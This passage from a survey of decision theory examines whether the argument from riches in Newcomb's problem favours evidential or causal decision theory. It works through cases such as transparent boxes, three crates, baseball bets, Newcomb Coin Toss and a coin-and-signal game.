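Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, also object to Lewis's remark that the riches were reserved for the irrational. They reply that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." They propose a third theory, on which you should treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function in advance, so they recommend taking one box.

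Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a predictor can make any theory look good. A predictor could pay a fortune to exactly those people who follow the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and their wealth would not make it a good rule. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a problem unfair because it rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do. If it predicts that you will take one box, the million will be there whatever your reasons. By their informal definition, a problem is fair if people's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on their behaviour in that problem, so Newcomb's problem is fair.

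Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone has a copy of a person called Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always loses and other people might win. This seems unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition that excludes such cases.

A two-boxer can accept the objection's description of the predictor. Lewis applies the labels V-rational and U-rational to choices, regardless of the reasoning behind them. If taking one box is the irrational choice, then a predictor who leaves a million for expected one-boxers is pre-rewarding an irrational choice, even without knowing or caring that it is irrational. The objection matters if someone takes Lewis to mean that the predictor looks for irrational people, but his argument does not need that.

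The more serious disagreement is about what you can do to get the million. Yudkowsky and Soares say that you only have to take one box predictably. Two-boxers answer that the prediction has already been made, and that someone whose box is empty would get nothing by taking only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the prediction still depends on your decision, though not causally, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. This is another account of what a choice makes a difference to, so the disagreement is again the one that Bales identified.

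The comparison with calculators also does not fit every predictor. Neal describes one who sorts people into categories by traits such as education and blood pressure, and predicts from the past choices of people in each category. This predictor has no model of your reasoning. In the lesion case, Yudkowsky and Soares regard the correlation between smoking and cancer as merely statistical, and they would smoke. Neal's predictor seems more like the lesion than like a second calculator, so their defence of one-boxing may not apply to it.

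### Counting the wealth that a choice adds

In another proposal for two-boxers, from Gallow's dialogue, Chloe first tries to make the comparison fair by asking how each choice would do against the same series of boxes. This test makes both choices irrational in a game where you must choose one of two doors and an 80% reliable predictor puts $100 behind the door it predicts you won't choose. If you always choose the black door, you average $20, while the white door would have averaged $80 in the same rounds. If you always choose white, the figures are reversed.

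Chloe then stops trying to equalise the opportunities and lets each player keep their own series of boxes. She asks how much money their choices added to what was already there. A person who inherits a fortune and loses some of it may still be richer than a careful investor who started with little, but that doesn't make the heir better at investing. Chloe measures the wealth a choice adds by taking what it paid and subtracting what the alternative would have paid in the same rounds. In a game with two options, a choice is irrational if the other option would do better on this measure.

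With a 90% reliable predictor, the two boxes together hold an average of $101,000 for a two-boxer, who takes all of it. They hold an average of $901,000 for a one-boxer, who leaves $1,000 behind. The one-boxer ends up far richer because more money was on offer. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the two-boxer can answer the charge by asking why the one-boxer gave up $1,000.

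Erica says she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe replies that the million was there anyway. Erica admits she did not cause that. But she thinks leaving the thousand is evidence that the million is there, and that this evidence is enough for her to take credit for the million. So Chloe's measure does not avoid the deadlock, because it depends on a causal view of what a person's choices have earned.

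It also has a drawback, which Erica shows with a game in which you can take only one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take X. The predictor is again 90% reliable.

| Choice | Average payoff | What the alternative would have averaged | Wealth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
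| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Both envelopes lose money on Chloe's measure, but X loses less, so she has to take X, even though it pays $10 on average and the other envelope pays a certain $20. Chloe accepts this result and says that rational people care about the wealth they create rather than the wealth they end up with, but Erica calls it silly.

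Taking X is harder to defend than two-boxing. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that there was nothing more to take, but someone who takes X and finds it empty could have had the $20 instead.

Lewis does not have to follow Chloe here. On his theory, X has the higher U only if you think the probability that the $100 is there is above 20%. That probability is 10% if you are sure you will take X, which makes Y better, and 90% if you are sure you will take Y, which makes X better. So U gives no settled answer in this game, but it does not rank X above Y for someone who is confident of taking X. Lewis's defence of two-boxing needs only the fact that the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, and neither envelope has such an advantage.

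## Whether new cases can break the standoff

Lewis could not construct a case in which one-boxers foreseeably end up poorer. But he ruled out only cases in which a follower of V is sure, when choosing, that the irrational choice alone will be richly pre-rewarded, so a follower of V might still lose money predictably in some other way. Other philosophers have since tried different kinds of cases, and two have tried to strengthen the original argument against two-boxers.

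### Transparent boxes

Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only for people it expects to leave the thousand behind, even though they can see it. Gibbard and Harper discussed a version of this case, and Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses one to dismiss the argument from riches.

Suppose both boxes are transparent. If you see that the million is missing, V (evidential expected value) is $0 for taking the empty box alone and $1,000 for taking both. If you see the million, V is $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both. Evidential and causal decision theorists therefore both take both boxes. The predictor expects this and usually leaves them only the thousand, while people who would decline a visible $1,000 usually find the million.

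Evidential decision theorists can work all this out before they see the boxes. They have to admit that a predictor can openly make people rich for a choice they consider irrational, which sounds like the common ground Lewis was looking for. His narrower claim still holds because it is about the time of choice. Once you have seen an empty box, you are sure the million is missing whatever you do, so you no longer expect the other choice to pay better.

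Gallow's dialogue includes a version with cups. Fred sees $100 in the left cup and $10 in the right, and takes only the $100. Erica, the one-boxer, sees an empty left cup and takes the $10. She denies that Fred's winnings make him more rational, because he saw different contents and so faced a different choice. Schwarz reports that Ahmed applies his own standard of foreseeability here, because nobody looking at an empty box can foresee a million.

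This is close to the two-boxers' own excuse that there was no million to take. Erica can use it here and reject it in Newcomb's problem only if it matters whether players can see the contents, and two-boxers disagree with her that it does.

Wells describes a variant in which you may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, an evidential decision theorist expects that if she looks, she will take both boxes and average $101,000. If she pays not to look, she will take one box and average $900,000 minus the fee, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Paying to avoid free information looks strange, but causal decision theorists can't taunt her about being poorer, because she still ends up richer than they do.

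### Three crates

Hare and Hedden (2016), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, renew the attack on causal decision theory with a case that they think avoids the standoff. Houdini, who predicts perfectly, fills three crates according to which one he expects you to take, and you may take only one. The table follows the pattern of their case, with some amounts chosen for illustration.

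| Houdini's prediction | In crate A | In crate B | In crate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| You take B | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You take C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and pays more in the first row. A causal decision theorist who knows how she thinks can therefore be certain that she won't take A. Since Houdini is never wrong, she can also be certain that he didn't predict A, which eliminates the first row. In the remaining rows, C never pays less than B and sometimes pays more, so she rules out B as well. She takes C, which is empty, while people who take A get a million.

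For the last step, Hare and Hedden also assume that a self-aware, rational person will not surprise herself. They need this assumption because once the agent is certain of taking C, she believes that all three crates are empty, so U is zero for each and gives her no reason to prefer C.

In Newcomb's problem, each theory does better by the comparison its defenders prefer. Hare and Hedden argue that their case is different. People who take C do far worse than people who take A by the evidential comparison, and they do no better by the causal one, because every choice pays nothing when all the crates are empty.

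Bales accepts the reasoning that leads to C but replies that the deadlock came from the dispute about what a choice makes a difference to, and never depended on each side winning its own comparison. On the causal account, someone facing three empty crates loses nothing by taking C, so ending up poor is no evidence that she chose wrongly. Wells likewise says that his objection to the original argument applies to this one.

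Bales seems right about the comparison of fortunes, although reasoning your way to an empty crate is still unattractive. The case does not bear on Lewis's claim, because taking A, the choice that pays well, also has the highest V.

### Bets on baseball

Arntzenius offers a case in which evidential decision theorists seem to do worse. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no other information, she would expect to gain $0.70 a game by backing the Yankees and lose $0.70 by backing the Red Sox.

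But before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, she gains $2 by betting on the Red Sox or $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that it will lose, she loses $1 by betting on the Red Sox or $2 by betting on the Yankees. As an evidential decision theorist, she backs the Red Sox either way. Arntzenius's causal decision theorist always backs the Yankees, because they have a 90% chance of winning and neither bet affects that chance.

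| Over 100 games | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | 90 games at +$1 | 10 games at −$2 | +$70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | 10 games at +$2 | 90 games at −$1 | −$70 |

One of Ahmed and Price's two objections is that the case is subtly incoherent, for reasons they draw from Michael Dummett's discussion of when a person can coherently believe in affecting the past. If Mary has heard that she will win and can still choose either bet, she can treat her bet as settling who wins the game. But the Yankees are supposed to win nine games in ten whatever she bets.

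Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who agrees that the argument fails, separates Mary's position before the announcement from her position after it. Beforehand, she expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, and evidential decision theory doesn't recommend it. The theory recommends that bet only after the announcement, when she expects it to do better. Among people who hear the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always finish $1 ahead. Arntzenius combines the theory's advice after the announcement with Mary's expectation before it.

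So the case doesn't contradict Lewis. At the time of choice, Mary never expects the V-irrational bet to pay more.

The causal decision theorist's profit is also less secure than it looks. Backing the Yankees has the higher U only if they have more than a two-thirds probability of winning. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet and is confident that she will back the Yankees. She should conclude that the Yankees will lose, which gives her a reason to switch to the Red Sox. But if she becomes confident that she will back the Red Sox, she should expect the Yankees to win, which gives her a reason to switch back. Arntzenius avoids this by assuming that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Wells tries letting her pay a small fee to keep the predictor silent for the whole series, but a self-aware causal decision theorist also pays it and ends up no richer than an evidential one.

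### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own case is designed to avoid these problems. It builds on his coin-toss game, where a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice and you can take it for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin has settled the contents, a reliable predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box and then sets a light:

| | Predictor expects you to take it free | Predictor expects you to buy |
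|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Light on | Coin toss sets the light |
| Box holds the invoice | Coin toss sets the light | Light off |

You may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Eva, the evidential decision theorist, knows that she will buy the box if she looks. Suppose, for simplicity, that she thinks the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box shows that the predictor expected her to buy it. In that case the light is on only if the box holds the check, so she is certain to gain $3,000. Taking the box for free carries a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth only about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free guarantees the invoice and a loss of $4,000. Buying it gives her a one-in-three chance of the check, for an average loss of about $3,667. Buying has the higher V in both cases.

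| Average result of looking and then: | When the light is on | When the light is off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the box | +$3,000 (25% of rounds) | −$3,667 (75% of rounds) | −$2,000 |
| Taking it free | +$2,667 (75% of rounds) | −$4,000 (25% of rounds) | +$1,000 |

Before she sees the light, Eva agrees that buying is a bad idea, because the check is 50% likely whether or not she buys. She therefore pays $2,000 to stop herself from seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a round. Casey, the causal decision theorist, has no need to pay, because taking the box for free leaves her $3,000 better off than buying it, whatever the light shows. She looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000 a round.

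The figures reverse as they do in the baseball case. Buyers do better under either light but worse overall. Wells improves on Arntzenius in two ways. Eva's fee is a loss she can foresee when she decides to pay it, and Casey's choice doesn't depend on what she expects herself to do. The two women also find the check equally often, so Eva can't blame luck. Wells offers causal decision theorists a taunt of their own, "when it's fair, why ya poor?", and concludes that evidential decision theory is false.

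One reply is that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself. If she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free, this plan would have the highest V and she would do as well as Casey. Some philosophers hold that a theory is not at fault for bad results that arise only when people can't bind themselves. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability doesn't explain why Eva does worse.

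In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He identifies four possible decision problems in the example and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal ones in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's central complaint is that Eva and Casey start with different evidence. Eva knows she will follow evidential decision theory after looking, while Casey knows she will follow causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist who expected to become an evidential one before the second choice would pay the fee too.

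Weatherson thinks Ahmed can't consistently give this reply. The players in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, since the two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty and the one-boxer thinks it is full. If different beliefs make a comparison unfair, the comparison in the original argument from riches is unfair too.

In Newcomb's problem, Eva and Casey can agree about the V of each option and differ only over which one they will take. At the start of Wells's game, however, they disagree about what looking is worth, because looking would lead Eva to buy the box and lose an average of $2,000. Ahmed therefore has a good objection to comparing their first decisions in isolation. But Eva expects to buy the box only because she follows evidential decision theory, so the theory still contributes to her loss.

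Wells says that Lewis's conclusion was premature, but he reconciles the two results in a footnote. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides who gets the check, so nobody pre-rewards any choice. Eva envies Casey's whole course of action, but at each step she takes the option with the higher V.

### Paying for bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Ahmed's objection to Wells and propose a case in which the agents don't differ in this way. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He then sees a light in each of two rounds. After tails, each light has a 90% chance of being red and is otherwise green. After heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the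 same choice each time he sees red.

Whether John pays affects how strongly a red light supports tails, though it doesn't affect the coin. If he is someone who doesn't pay, seeing red makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, he may be seeing red only because he paid in the previous round, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version with bright and dim lights, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, the probability of torture is about 87% if he pays. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, assuming he cares much more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar.

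The kidnappers torture people who pay just as often as people who don't, so paying only costs money. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from riches counts against evidential decision theory here. An evidential decision theorist could reply by counting occasions of seeing red instead of counting people. Torture follows a smaller share of these occasions among payers, but only because payers make themselves see red more often. This defence is much less attractive than the one-boxer's, because a one-boxer at least leaves with a million dollars.

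Lewis's claim still holds. John never expects the V-irrational choice to be richly pre-rewarded, and people who refuse to pay end up only a dollar or two better off.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson looks for a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint about different evidence. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees the result but Demon does not. Chooser publicly plays Up or Down, and Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Demon has already made an almost perfect prediction of Chooser's strategy, meaning what Chooser would do after heads and after tails. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

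| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone plays Up, since it pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Demon knows this. If Demon expects Up after tails as well, Chooser's play gives no useful information, and Demon guesses by tossing another coin. If Demon expects Down after tails, Up looks like a sign of heads and Down like a sign of tails. The average payoffs after tails are therefore:

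| Choice after tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist assumes that Demon has predicted correctly, compares 34 with 44 and plays Down. This choice reveals how the coin landed, so Chooser gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. On Gallow's causal theory, Chooser adds up each row and plays Up, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Because Chooser now plays Up whatever the coin shows, Demon has to guess, and the four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 average 127.

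This does not favor causal decision theory in general because, as Weatherson points out, causal decision theorists disagree about choices like the one after tails, and some of them would play Down. On Lewis's theory, Up has the higher U only if Chooser thinks the probability that Demon expected Up is above 25%.

Weatherson argues that Ahmed can't make the same complaint here. Whatever theory Choosers follow, they believe they would have played Up after heads and that Demon would have predicted it. So their different choices after tails don't come from different beliefs about what they would do elsewhere in the game.

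Gallow is criticizing the argument from riches, which he thinks evidential decision theorists cannot coherently use against their opponents while ignoring it here. He doesn't conclude that evidential decision theory is false. His own theory does worse in Newcomb's problem, so if losing in one case refuted a theory, both would be refuted.

He also shows that the result has little to do with the choice in dispute. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with x, the average under Gallow's theory is (108 + x)/4, which falls below 42 when x is less than 60. Evidential decision theorists would then be richer on average, although neither theory's recommendations change as long as x is above 0. The theories differ only on what to do after tails, when x is no longer available. Under both, Chooser should consider only what can still happen, but the comparison of average payoffs depends on which theory would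 have been best to adopt before the coin landed.

An evidential decision theorist could answer that only what Chooser can foresee after tails should count. At that point, people who play Down can expect 44 and people who play Up only 34. But this answer again uses Ahmed's standard of foreseeability, which Schwarz thinks already assumes evidential decision theory.

Weatherson leaves open whether people can use the argument if they reject the assumption that only what can still happen matters. Some defenders of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, reject that assumption. They would leave the visible $1,000 in the transparent-box case, and they usually find the million in the other box.
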